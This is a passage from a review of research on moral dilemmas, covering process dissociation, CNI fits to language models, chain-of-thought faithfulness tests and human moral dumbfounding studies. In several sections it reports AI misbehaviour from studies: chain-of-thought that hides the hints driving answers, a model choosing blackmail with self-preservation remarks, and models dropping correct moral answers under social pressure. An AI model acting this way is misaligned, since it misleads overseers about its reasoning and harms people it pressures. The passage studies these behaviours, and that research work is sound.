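Process dissociation requires only verdicts on two versions of each dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) gives the example of a driver who can avoid a mother and her child only by swerving into an old lady. In this "incongruent" version, the traditional high-conflict kind of dilemma, concern for the outcome favours swerving and aversion to causing harm opposes it. In the "congruent" version, swerving would hit a group of children instead of the old lady, so both inclinations oppose it.

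The method assumes that the utilitarian inclination determines the answer with probability *U*. When it doesn't, the deontological inclination leads the person to reject the harm with probability *D*. If neither inclination determines the answer, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

P(reject harm | congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

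*U* is the rate at which a model rejects harm in congruent dilemmas minus the rate at which it does so in incongruent ones. *D* is the incongruent rate divided by 1 − *U*. If a model rejects harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 40% of incongruent ones, *U* is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and *D* is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

Suppose the same model reasons before answering, and its rejection rate in incongruent dilemmas falls from 40% to 20%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

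| Invented example | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| After reasoning, stronger concern for outcomes | 95% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| After reasoning, weaker aversion to harm | 70% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

An experimenter who used only incongruent dilemmas, as most trolley studies do, would see utilitarian verdicts rise from 60% to 80% in both cases. Congruent dilemmas distinguish the two cases, because a model with a weaker aversion to harm also accepts 30% of harms that make the outcome worse, up from 10%, even though a utilitarian would reject them.

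Ludwig and colleagues used the method to study why people object more to some harms than to others. They expected people to be more averse to harm when it was a means to the good outcome, but equally concerned about outcomes. Using harm as a means raised *D*, but it also lowered *U*, as did inflicting the harm in person. If the same is true of the footbridge dilemma, people reject the push both because it repels them and because they give less weight to the five lives.

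However, the equations do not represent conflict between the two inclinations within a dilemma, because they attribute each answer to only one of them. A model without separate utilitarian and deontological inclinations can also produce substantial estimates of both by following a single rule. Suppose a model accepts a harm only if it saves at least three more people than it kills, and six of ten incongruent dilemmas meet this condition. The model rejects every congruent harm and 40% of the incongruent ones, so *U* is 0.6 and *D* is 1.

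The method also fails for very consistent respondents. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it on people who had discussed dilemmas with chatbots that argued for utilitarian or deontological principles. They excluded five participants who gave the utilitarian answer every time, because *U* is then 1 and *D* is undefined (zero divided by zero). Language models often give the same verdict on every run, so the problem could arise more often with them.

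### Adding a preference for inaction

In both versions of the driver's dilemma, rejecting the harm means doing nothing. *CAN Algorithm* notes that someone might also pull the lever in the switch case because they generally prefer to act. Process dissociation does not estimate this preference separately.

The CNI model, which Ng, Luke and Gawronski applied to people's answers, separately measures sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to norms (*N*) and preference for inaction (*I*). An *I* of 0.5 means no preference either way. As Gawronski and Ng describe in *Beyond Trolleyology* (2025), the model compares four versions of each dilemma, which combine a norm for or against the act with benefits greater or smaller than the costs.

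Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, fitted this model to three language models' answers to 12 realistic stories in all four versions. The table shows how often each model accepted the act when nobody was observing its decision.

| Model | Forbidden, benefits greater | Forbidden, costs greater | Required, benefits greater | Required, costs greater | *C* | *N* | *I* |
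|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | 9% | 8% | 75% | 58% | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 58% | 75% | 92% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The reasoning-trained DeepSeek-R1 accepted forbidden acts with greater benefits 67% of the time, against 9% and 0% for the other two models. But it accepted forbidden acts almost as often when they would do more harm than good. Its estimated sensitivity to consequences is zero, and it differs from the other models in being readier to act and responding less to norms. A study using only ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, where the forbidden act has greater benefits, would have made the model look far more utilitarian than the other two.

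Each percentage is based on 120 answers, but only about 12 of them are independent. Wu and Deng asked every question ten times at a temperature of 0, which makes a model repeat its answers, and almost every rate in their results is a multiple of one twelfth. The gap between 67% and 58% therefore comes from a single story. The three models also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not explain why DeepSeek-R1 chose to act more often.

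A high *I* can also come from a bias towards the word "no", like the one Huang found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accepting an act in this experiment meant answering "yes", so such a bias would look like a preference for inaction. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models favoured inaction more strongly than people do and also had a yes–no bias that people lacked.

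Wu and Deng also asked for confidence ratings from 1 to 7, which could have shown signs of conflict. The norm and the outcome disagree when a forbidden act would do more good than harm, or a required act more harm than good, so conflict should lower confidence in those two versions. They report higher confidence when a norm required the act than when it forbade it. Each side of that comparison combines one conflicting version with one non-conflicting version, so it provides little evidence about conflict.

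### Uncertainty in ambiguous cases

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, compared how uncertain 28 models were in two sets of moral scenarios. One action was clearly better in the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, while neither was clearly better in the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to tell a white lie. The researchers asked each question in six forms, varying the template and the order of the actions, and measured the entropy of the choices.

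Scherrer and colleagues' design separates uncertainty about the case from sensitivity to the wording. Suppose a model chooses to tell the lie in half of its answers. It might be evenly split under every form of the question, or it might always tell the lie under three forms and never under the other three. Only the evenly split model could be showing moral conflict, but the overall entropy is 1 bit either way. Scherrer and colleagues therefore added a consistency score, which (with logarithms to base 2) is 1 for the evenly split model and 0 for the other.

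Most models were decisive in the low-ambiguity cases and uncertain in the high-ambiguity ones. A model with two competing inclinations would behave this way, but so would a model with a single process and little basis for choosing. The high-ambiguity cases were both harder and more evenly balanced, and the experiment could not separate the effects of difficulty and balance.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reused 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to test 22 models. In one scenario, the only way to save hostages is to kill a gang's leader. For 19 of the models, the median probability of breaking the moral rule was below 0.5, and newer releases from most developers followed the rules more firmly than older ones. Switching reasoning on in an additional test made only a marginal difference.

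This could mean that newer models have less conflict, or only that training has taught them to answer firmly regardless of conflict. One result favours the second explanation. When the researchers spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life, models became more likely to break it. Most shifts from this and other added context were between 5 and 15 percentage points, and they were about as large in models that firmly followed the rules as in models that wavered. The benefits evidently still influence a model whose verdict looks settled, much as Białek and De Neys argue they do for people who reject a sacrifice. These shifts are averages over many scenarios, though, so they don't establish that a model is conflicted about any single one.

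The models don't always give firm answers in the same scenarios as people. The researchers had 132 people judge 20 of the scenarios and sorted each scenario by whether people mostly kept the rule, mostly broke it or split fairly evenly. GPT-4o mini, the best match in their comparison, fell into the same category as people in 65% of the scenarios.

### Hard choices without a clash of values

*Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025) comes closer to separating conflict from difficulty. It uses an existing test with three kinds of trade-off. A "tragic" trade-off is between two values that people hold sacred, as when the head of a company can afford either safer working conditions or less pollution. A "taboo" trade-off is between a sacred value and an ordinary one, such as safety and profit. A "routine" trade-off is between two ordinary values, such as higher pay and a shorter commute.

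People find taboo trade-offs easy because they put the sacred value first. They find routine trade-offs harder and tragic ones harder still, which suggests that a conflict between sacred values adds difficulty beyond that of a close choice. Four models took the test 15 times each in April 2025. Their average difficulty ratings were 2.30 for taboo trade-offs, 4.69 for tragic ones and 4.93 for routine ones, and the last two did not differ significantly. GPT-4o matched the human ordering in 13 of its 15 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it in only one, and rated routine trade-offs a full point harder than tragic ones.

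Most of these models, then, rated choices between sacred values as no harder than ordinary close decisions. The ratings may not mean much. Hubbard and colleagues point out that the models called tragic trade-offs difficult but chose between the options more decisively than people do. The test also used few scenarios, and a model that ranks workers' safety above pollution would have found that "tragic" choice easy. None of the trade-offs in their examples requires killing anyone, so the aversion in Greene's theory may never have been triggered.

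### Looking for two inclinations inside a model

A model might give a firm verdict even when its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text, show a conflict. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, searched the activations of 14 models for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction for care, **v**, they averaged the activations for scenarios about care, subtracted the average for comparison scenarios, and scaled the difference to length 1. For a new text with activations **h**, the dot product **v** · **h** measures how far the activations extend in that direction.

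Yu and colleagues then added multiples of **v** to a model's activations as it ran, and its judgments about the corresponding concern shifted predictably. The directions therefore influence the judgments rather than merely correlating with them. The researchers conclude that the five concerns have partly separate representations.

This kind of conflict requires separate representations, but they don't establish it, because a model may represent care in one story and loyalty in another without ever representing both at once. A test of Greene's theory would need to measure two directions in the model's activations while it reads the footbridge case, one for aversion to the harmful act and one for the benefit. If both were strongly active, and weakening either one shifted the verdict as expected, the model would contain opposing influences on the same answer.

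Labelling such a direction correctly is difficult. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) identified neurons, the individual units of a network, that responded to a moral difference between two situations. These neurons accounted for 5% to 9% of the moral preference in four Llama models, but they mattered about as much for prudential judgments, where the same harm raised no moral question. Adding a single shared direction shifted both moral and non-moral judgments in all 14 models tested. A direction that looks like an aversion to pushing people might therefore represent bad outcomes of every kind, including those with no moral significance. The shared direction doesn't rule out conflict either, since it could represent a verdict that already combines several influences.

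### A test at equal difficulty

None of the studies gathered here compares high-conflict with low-conflict sacrificial dilemmas that are equally difficult. The congruent dilemmas in process dissociation are easier than the incongruent ones, and Scherrer and colleagues' low-ambiguity scenarios are easier than their high-ambiguity ones. Madur's disputed scenarios are cases on which different models disagreed, but they may have been easy for each individual model. The studies also don't show whether a model writes more about the footbridge dilemma than about an equally hard question without a conflict, because the token counts Madur reports are averages for each model.

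A suitable test would pair each high-conflict dilemma with a hard choice that involves only one consideration. The footbridge dilemma, for example, could be paired with the choice of a coastguard who can send one boat to either of two groups. Six people on a sandbank each have a 50% chance of surviving until it arrives, and four people on a raft each have an 80% chance. Sending the boat to the sandbank would save an average of 3.0 people, and sending it to the raft would save 3.2. The choice is close, but saving lives is the only consideration, and the coastguard doesn't have to harm anyone to do it.

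To match the dilemmas for difficulty, researchers could have people rate them beforehand. But the coastguard's arithmetic may be trivial for a model, so they should also keep only pairs on which the model's direct answers vary about equally. They would then turn thinking on and record the semantic entropy of the verdicts over several wordings, the length of the reasoning, and any refusals. If difficulty alone drives these measures, the two kinds of dilemma should produce similar results. Longer reasoning and more reversals on the footbridge would suggest that conflict has an effect beyond difficulty.

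The next step would be to remove one side of the conflict. If a lever rather than a push drops the man onto the track, the numbers stay the same but the aversion should weaken, so endorsements should rise and become more consistent. A matching change to the coastguard case, such as sending the boat by radio instead of by hand signal, should make no difference. Researchers with access to a model's activations could also suppress its representation of the aversion. If the model then endorsed the push more often but its choices in the coastguard case stayed the same, this would show that a distinct influence had been opposing the push, though not that it belonged to a separate process.

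## Tests of whether the written reasoning produces the verdict

A model's written reasoning about the footbridge dilemma isn't deliberation if the model would have given the same verdict whatever it wrote. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning, and the answer the model had already settled on the pre-committed answer. Researchers test for post-hoc reasoning by changing the reasoning or the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. Much of this work uses science questions or other tasks with correct answers, so only part of it bears directly on moral verdicts.

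### Four tests on a footbridge answer

Suppose a model reads the full footbridge case, writes these four sentences and then answers "no":

1. Five people will die unless something stops the trolley.
2. Pushing the man would stop it, and one death is better than five.
3. But he threatens nobody, and pushing him would use his death as a tool.
4. Killing an innocent person is wrong, even to save others.

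In the truncation test, an experimenter cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and immediately asks the model for its verdict. If further sentences no longer change the verdict, it was probably already fixed before the model wrote them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced this test on non-moral tasks. The table shows invented results for two models that wrote the same four sentences, with 100 verdicts at each cutoff.

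| Reasoning kept | Model A answers "no" | Model B answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 45 |
| Sentence 1 | 96 | 42 |
| Sentences 1–2 | 95 | 20 |
| Sentences 1–3 | 98 | 81 |
| All four | 99 | 98 |

Model A could reach this verdict without its reasoning. Model B's verdict changed with the argument, becoming more utilitarian after the second sentence and less so after the third.

Truncation cannot show whether different reasoning would have changed Model A's verdict. To test this, the experimenter alters the text, for example by replacing the last two sentences with "Refusing would let five people die to keep one person's hands clean." If Model A still answers "no" 95 times, its verdict hardly depends on the text. If "no" falls to 30, the text can influence the verdict, and the original reasoning merely matched the answer the model would have given anyway.

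A filler test separates the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of the extra computation that comes with more tokens. The experimenter replaces the four sentences with an equally long description of the bridge. The content of the original sentences mattered if Model B then answers "no" about 45 times, as it did with no reasoning, and probably didn't if it answers "no" 98 times.

In the last test, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as "A professor of ethics thinks the answer is yes." Suppose Model B's "yes" verdicts rise from 2 to 40, and only 10 of those 40 chains of thought mention the professor. In that case, about 28 verdicts changed because of a hint that their chains of thought don't mention. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents what produced the answer.

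### Replacing a model's moral reasoning

The most direct test on moral questions comes from *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas. For 30 of them, experts in moral philosophy wrote arguments of about 500 words for each of the two possible actions. The researchers recorded each model's choice after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument and asked again.

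Arguments for the opposite action changed 81% of choices in GPT-oss-120b and 92% in DeepSeek-R1. Arguments for the action the model had already chosen changed only 2% and 10%, so the switch to an expert's writing cannot explain the effect. The figures for a third model were 84% and 1%, though the paper's text and table give it different names.

*MoReBench* concludes that chains of thought are probably faithful in moral settings, but this claim is stronger than its experiment supports. The experts argued for a conclusion, so a model could have copied that conclusion without following the argument. The experiment also doesn't test what determined the original text, only whether changing the text can change the verdict. A model might lean towards "no" before writing anything, write an argument for "no" because of that leaning, and then base its verdict on the argument. Replacing the argument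 would then change the verdict, even though the original reasoning had added nothing to the initial leaning.

Evidence of such early leanings comes from another task. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether reasoning models would call a tool, such as a piece of software. A simple classifier could identify the decision from a model's activations with high confidence, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning tokens. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the other decision, behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model then often justified the new decision in its chain of thought.

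A decision about using a tool may form earlier than a verdict on a hard dilemma. Researchers could check this by trying to read a model's verdict on the footbridge dilemma from its activations before it starts reasoning, then letting it reason. They could focus on runs where the early verdict was "yes" and the final one was "no". If reversing the argument in those runs also reversed the final verdict, the reasoning would have caused the change.

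The filler test has one counterpart in a moral setting, the restatement task in *Principled Under Pressure*. The Llama model chose the action that violated its own judgment about 30% as often after moral reasoning as after restatement. For OLMo-3, whose reasoning often hit the length limit, the figure was about 70%, so the content of the reasoning mattered much less.

The most striking sentences in a model's reasoning may have little effect on its verdict, even when the reasoning as a whole matters. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this in a scenario where a model can resort to blackmail, by removing sentences and having the model rewrite the rest many times. Statements about self-preservation, which a reader might find the most telling motive, hardly affected the decision. Removing them changed the distribution of decisions by a KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ)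 of 0.001 to 0.003. For a model that chose blackmail half the time, that would be roughly two to four percentage points. Similarly, in an answer to the footbridge dilemma, a sentence about human dignity might have little effect on the verdict while a plainer sentence determines it.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, planted hints in science questions that eleven models could usually answer correctly. Simple hints put a wrong answer in the text surrounding the question, while complex hints gave it only as the result of a calculation.

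All eleven models followed simple hints more often than they chose the same wrong answer without a hint, and their reasoning often didn't mention the hint. The rate at which they followed a hint without mentioning it exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 points in two models and by 38 points in GPT-5.5. With complex hints, this rate fell close to the baseline in most models. A model that has to work out a complex hint in writing leaves a record of using it, but it can follow a simple hint without writing about it.

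The footbridge dilemma resembles the simple case because a model doesn't have to work out the facts, so its written reasoning need not include what actually influenced the verdict. This is an inference from science questions, though, and models may write out more than they need to. In a further experiment with hints of varying difficulty, Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have decoded it without writing anything out.

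### Pushing moral verdicts in both directions

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, applied social pressure to nine models, including GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models. They used 2,000 moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark and 1,000 factual ones, each with two options and a correct label. Before the question, they added a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or a majority of respondents favoured one of the options.

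Kim and Flanigan measured how often a misleading note made a model abandon a correct answer, and how often a helpful note made it correct a wrong one. On factual questions, strong helpful notes worked 40.2% of the time and misleading ones 31.8%. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8% and 37.1%. They conclude that models are "direction-blind" on moral questions, following good and bad advice equally.

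The equal rates can be explained by labels that are unrelated to the models' answers. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the moral labels only 50.3% of the time, which is chance. Suppose a model first answers A and then sees a note favouring B. The note counts as misleading if the label is A and helpful if the label is B, but the model sees the same note either way. If the labels are unrelated to its answers, the rates for misleading and helpful notes should be about equal, whatever the model's moral competence.

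GPT-4o's score of 48.6% also suggests a problem with the questions, because GPT-4.1 reached 96% on short moral questions in the prompt comparison by Thomas and colleagues. To check whether ambiguous questions explained their result, Kim and Flanigan kept only those on which at least seven of the nine models agreed. The result held, but their counts imply that answers to these questions matched the labels only 51% of the time. A shared bias towards one letter could produce that pattern, because each letter was correct equally often.

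The effect of reasoning in this experiment doesn't depend on the labels in the same way. Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning raised the rate of following misleading moral notes from 37.1% to 50.7%, and helpful notes from 36.8% to 51.0%. Much of the average rise comes from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, whose rate for misleading notes rose from 11.5% to 90.7%. Without that model, the average rise is about 5 points instead of 14. Three of the nine models followed the notes less often when asked for reasoning.

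The GPT-4o results are better evidence that reasoning can increase compliance. When given misleading notes that cited experts, the model abandoned about 10% of its answers when it replied directly, 32% after one or two sentences of reasoning, and 56% in a smaller test with no limit on its reasoning. But if it gave its initial answers without reasoning, some of these changes could have happened without the notes.

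Kim and Flanigan also had GPT-4o-mini classify 500 chains of thought in which a model had changed its answer to match a misleading note. In 82% of the moral cases, the reasoning supported the changed answer. One model's reasoning, for instance, was that staying up late to help one's boss was commonly accepted, and so morally acceptable. In another 16%, the reasoning supported the original answer but the model still gave the changed one. That mismatch accounted for 35% of the cases on factual questions.

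In the mismatches, the written argument clearly did not determine the verdict. The larger group is harder to interpret. The note may have corrupted the reasoning, which then produced the verdict, or it may have changed the verdict first, and the model then wrote an argument to support it. Researchers cannot tell which happened by classifying finished texts, but they could by replacing the corrupted sentence and asking for the verdict again.

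### High-stage reasons and the choices that go with them

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* looks instead at the kind of reasons models give. It uses the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people move up through six stages of moral reasoning as they mature, though psychologists dispute the theory. The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and Kohlberg's case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. Other language models assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

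| Stage | Typical basis for the reasons | Model responses | Typical human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | Rules and laws | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | Abstract principles, such as a social contract | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | Universal ethical principles | 31% | about 5% |

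Models gave reasons from the top two stages 86% of the time. The share appears to be even higher in the paper's appendix, which shows Stage 4 responses from only two models, at about 11% each.

Prompting style made no statistically significant difference to the average stage, which was 5.20 when the researchers simply asked for a response, 5.48 when they asked for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 when they told the model to answer as a moral philosopher. These averages were so near the top of the scale that a prompt had little room to raise them. The test also doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning, because the direct responses must have contained reasons to be scored.

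The paper uses the term "moral decoupling" for cases in which a model gives a Stage 5 or 6 justification for a choice that the researchers considered typical of Stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two reasoning-trained models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Across all models, justifications and choices were still strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

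A choice alone probably cannot be assigned a stage, because the same choice can follow from reasons at different stages. Someone may refuse to push the man because they fear prison (Stage 1), because the law forbids killing (Stage 4) or because it is wrong to use a person merely as a means (Stage 6). In one of the paper's figures, breaking a rule is the expected choice for principled reasoning. By that standard, a model that gives a Kantian reason for refusing to push appears incoherent, even though its reason supports its choice.

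*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes that these patterns reflect "moral ventriloquism", in which models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the process behind it. Human raters and AI judges reward answers that mention rights and dignity, so training could teach a model to use this language regardless of what determines its choice. A model trained mainly for coding had a noticeably sparser moral vocabulary, which fits this explanation.

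The researchers present the idea as a hypothesis and say that establishing it would require evidence about the models' internal processes. They also concede that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what training rewards, which makes high scores hard to interpret. A model could also reason well without having gone through the stages of a human childhood. Since the researchers never altered a model's reasoning, their results cannot show whether the reasoning produced the verdict.

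Visible reconsideration is also an unreliable sign of deliberation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined 9,831 chains of thought about everyday disputes from three reasoning models and found signs of checking or reconsideration in 46% of them. When a model reconsidered under all three versions of the prompt, its verdicts agreed across the versions 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it never reconsidered. Hard cases probably cause both the reconsideration and the instability, since different models tended to reconsider on the same cases. But reconsidering evidently didn't produce stable verdicts in those cases, and QwQ-32B, whose reasoning often included "but wait", was the least stable model.

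### Whether unfaithful reasoning can still count

A chain of thought can leave out an important influence and still affect the verdict. In the invented hint test, the professor's opinion might have led Model B to generate an argument for pushing, and that argument might then have led to its verdict. The chain of thought would be unfaithful about where the argument came from, but it would still have helped produce the verdict. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* notes that post-hoc reasoning can also be faithful, since a model may accurately describe what had already determined its verdict.

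*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations help predict its other answers. For example, if a model says it refused to push in the footbridge case because nobody may use a person as a means, an observer should be able to predict that it will also refuse the organ transplant. The researchers had other models predict a model's answer to a similar question, with and without seeing its explanation. They divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible, so a rise from 80% to 86% would score 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.3.

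The 18 tested models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, and the conclusion also held when the researchers used chains of thought instead of explanations written for the user. Explanations therefore contain information about how models decide. However, only one of the seven sets of questions, a set of driverless-car dilemmas, was about morality. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Across all the questions, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor.

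People often explain their verdicts afterwards, as Haidt argues, and may keep a verdict when they can give no reason for it. Defenders of models can fairly cite this against anyone who demands more of models than of people. But it doesn't make a model's reasoning evidence of deliberation, because an explanation composed afterwards is poor evidence of deliberation in a person too. Psychologists can rewrite a model's reasoning halfway through a dilemma if that reasoning is open to editing. They can't do this with a person's thoughts, so they have had to rely on indirect methods such as deadlines and memory tasks.

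## Studies of moral dumbfounding with harmless taboos

Haidt's best-known evidence that people judge first and look for reasons afterwards comes from interviews about harmless taboos. These are acts, such as eating one's dead pet, that most people condemn even when a story makes clear that nobody gets hurt. Some interviewees stuck to their verdict while admitting they couldn't give a reason, which Haidt and his colleagues called moral dumbfounding. Psychologists still disagree about how often this happens.

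Harmless taboos provide a different test of reflection from sacrificial dilemmas. They involve no trade-off between lives, and someone who looks only at consequences has no reason to object to them. If reasoning makes people or models more utilitarian, it should make them more lenient about these acts.

### The original interviews

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) described interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, the adult siblings Julie and Mark have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, decide not to repeat it, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. In another, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a human body donated for research.

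The students also judged the Heinz dilemma, where there are obvious reasons both for and against stealing a drug. Two other tasks had little to do with morality. In one, the interviewer dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and asked students to drink it. In the other, he offered them $2 to sign a paper selling their soul, though a printed note on it said the contract wasn't binding.

After each answer, the interviewer argued the opposite side. If a student condemned the siblings because of the risk of birth defects, the interviewer pointed out that they had used contraception. If the student mentioned emotional damage, he replied that the siblings felt closer. He also argued that an act can be disgusting without being wrong.

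The researchers looked for several signs of dumbfounding, including confusion, abandoned arguments and bare assertions such as "It's just wrong to do that!" The clearest sign was a direct admission that the student thought the act was wrong but couldn't explain why. Twenty-three students made 38 such admissions about the siblings, and 11 students made 24 about the cannibalism, but there were only two about Heinz. The Heinz result shows that an argumentative interviewer doesn't leave students unable to explain their judgments on every topic.

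At the start, 20% of the students said the siblings' act was OK, and by the end 32% did. The remaining 68% includes anyone who kept condemning the act for a reason, though it is sometimes treated as the rate of dumbfounding. The finding was influential, but McHugh (2018) notes in *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!"* that direct support for dumbfounding had rested on this one small study, which never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

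### Whether people believe that nobody was hurt

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that most people have a good reason to condemn the siblings, because they don't believe the act was harmless. The researchers first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. The students found it believable that the siblings would keep the secret (average 83), but doubted that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

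Next, they repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the act. These students chose reasons from a list and could add their own. The interviewer then stressed the contraception, the secrecy and the lack of regrets, and stipulated that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict. During the interview, 15 of the 21 chose an option stating that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong.

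By the original standards, these students were dumbfounded. Yet when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 said they couldn't accept that there would be no bad consequences. Many had also given up reasons that the interviewer hadn't rebutted. Some, for instance, had objected that the siblings could have been harmed. Taking a risk can be wrong even when no harm results, as with drunk driving, so learning that the siblings were lucky doesn't answer this objection.

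Royzman and colleagues pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, and all agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would occur, so the interview had changed their stated views much more than their beliefs.

In the third, stricter study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students, spacing the questions over several weeks so that earlier answers would have less influence on later ones. They counted students as having no reason to condemn the siblings only if the students believed both that the act did no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when it harms someone. Only 14 students met both conditions, and four of them had said the act was not OK.

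Royzman and colleagues interviewed those four. One withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable, and a third said he had only been reporting society's view. The fourth kept his verdict without resolving the contradiction. The researchers therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or 1.9%, which was not significantly above zero. But with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

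Their results are also evidence against the idea that disgust causes the verdict. Students who doubted that the relationship would survive unharmed were much more likely to condemn the act, and physical disgust no longer predicted condemnation once the analysis included this doubt. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) likewise found that many people's verdicts on such taboos were sensitive to the likelihood of harm.

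Haidt can reply that people may first feel that the act is wrong and then infer that it must have done harm, a point Royzman and colleagues partly concede. Someone who sincerely does this has a reason and so isn't dumbfounded, but the reason came after the verdict, as Haidt's theory predicts. The critique is therefore stronger against dumbfounding than against the idea that intuition comes first.

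### Endorsing a reason and having one

In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied that people can agree with a reason that had nothing to do with their verdict. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded, Pat says, "Yeah exactly!", although he had already decided not to go.

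They also objected to the drop in the count from four students to one. In the follow-up interviews, interviewers confronted the students with their contradictions and invited them to revise their answers, which is itself social pressure. The original count, four in 53, is significantly more than zero, but only narrowly.

In their own studies, McHugh and colleagues used a questionnaire instead of an interviewer. Participants read the siblings' story and counterarguments, then answered a question about how there could be anything wrong with what the siblings did. They could answer that nothing was wrong, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. The researchers counted the second answer as dumbfounding.

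The researchers then compared three ways of excluding people who might have a reason for their verdict. The strictest, modelled on Royzman's test, excluded everyone who doubted that the act was harmless or endorsed the principle that breaking a norm is inherently wrong. The second excluded these people only if they had also mentioned the reason when asked to explain their verdict in their own words. The third also tested whether people applied the harm principle elsewhere, for example by condemning boxing and contact sports.

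| Participants | Dumbfounded, nobody excluded | Excluding anyone who endorsed a reason | Excluding only those who also stated it | Also requiring consistent use of the harm principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 | not tested |
| 111 | 21 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 61 | 10 of 73 |
| 502 | 88 | 9 of 84 | 52 of 294 | 69 of 345 |

The strictest rule wrongly excludes some people. In the largest study, 66 of the 125 people who said that nothing was wrong with the act had endorsed a reason to condemn it, so that reason can't have been guiding their verdict.

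The boxing test, by contrast, is too quick to reject harm as a person's reason. Someone can accept boxing, where trained participants take a known risk under agreed rules, and still worry that sex would harm a brother and sister. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles about harm. Failing to type a reason into a text box is also weak evidence that a person doesn't have one.

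The two groups of researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Under the strictest rule, nine people in the largest study still said they had no reason. They were 11% of the 84 who remained, but only 1.8% of all 502 participants, almost the same as Royzman's 1.9%. Under the looser rules, 10% to 14% of all participants in that study were dumbfounded. Dumbfounding probably occurs, but in a small minority of people, and most of those who condemn the siblings can say why.

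The measured rate of dumbfounding also depends on the method. In a computer task in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), 20% of one sample and 16% of another admitted to having no reason for their judgment. Also counting bare assertions such as "it's just wrong" raised these figures to 32% and 24%. Royzman and colleagues would treat many of those assertions as badly phrased statements of a rule. When they asked six students to expand on such assertions, all six appealed to a moral norm.

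### Memory load and the supply of reasons

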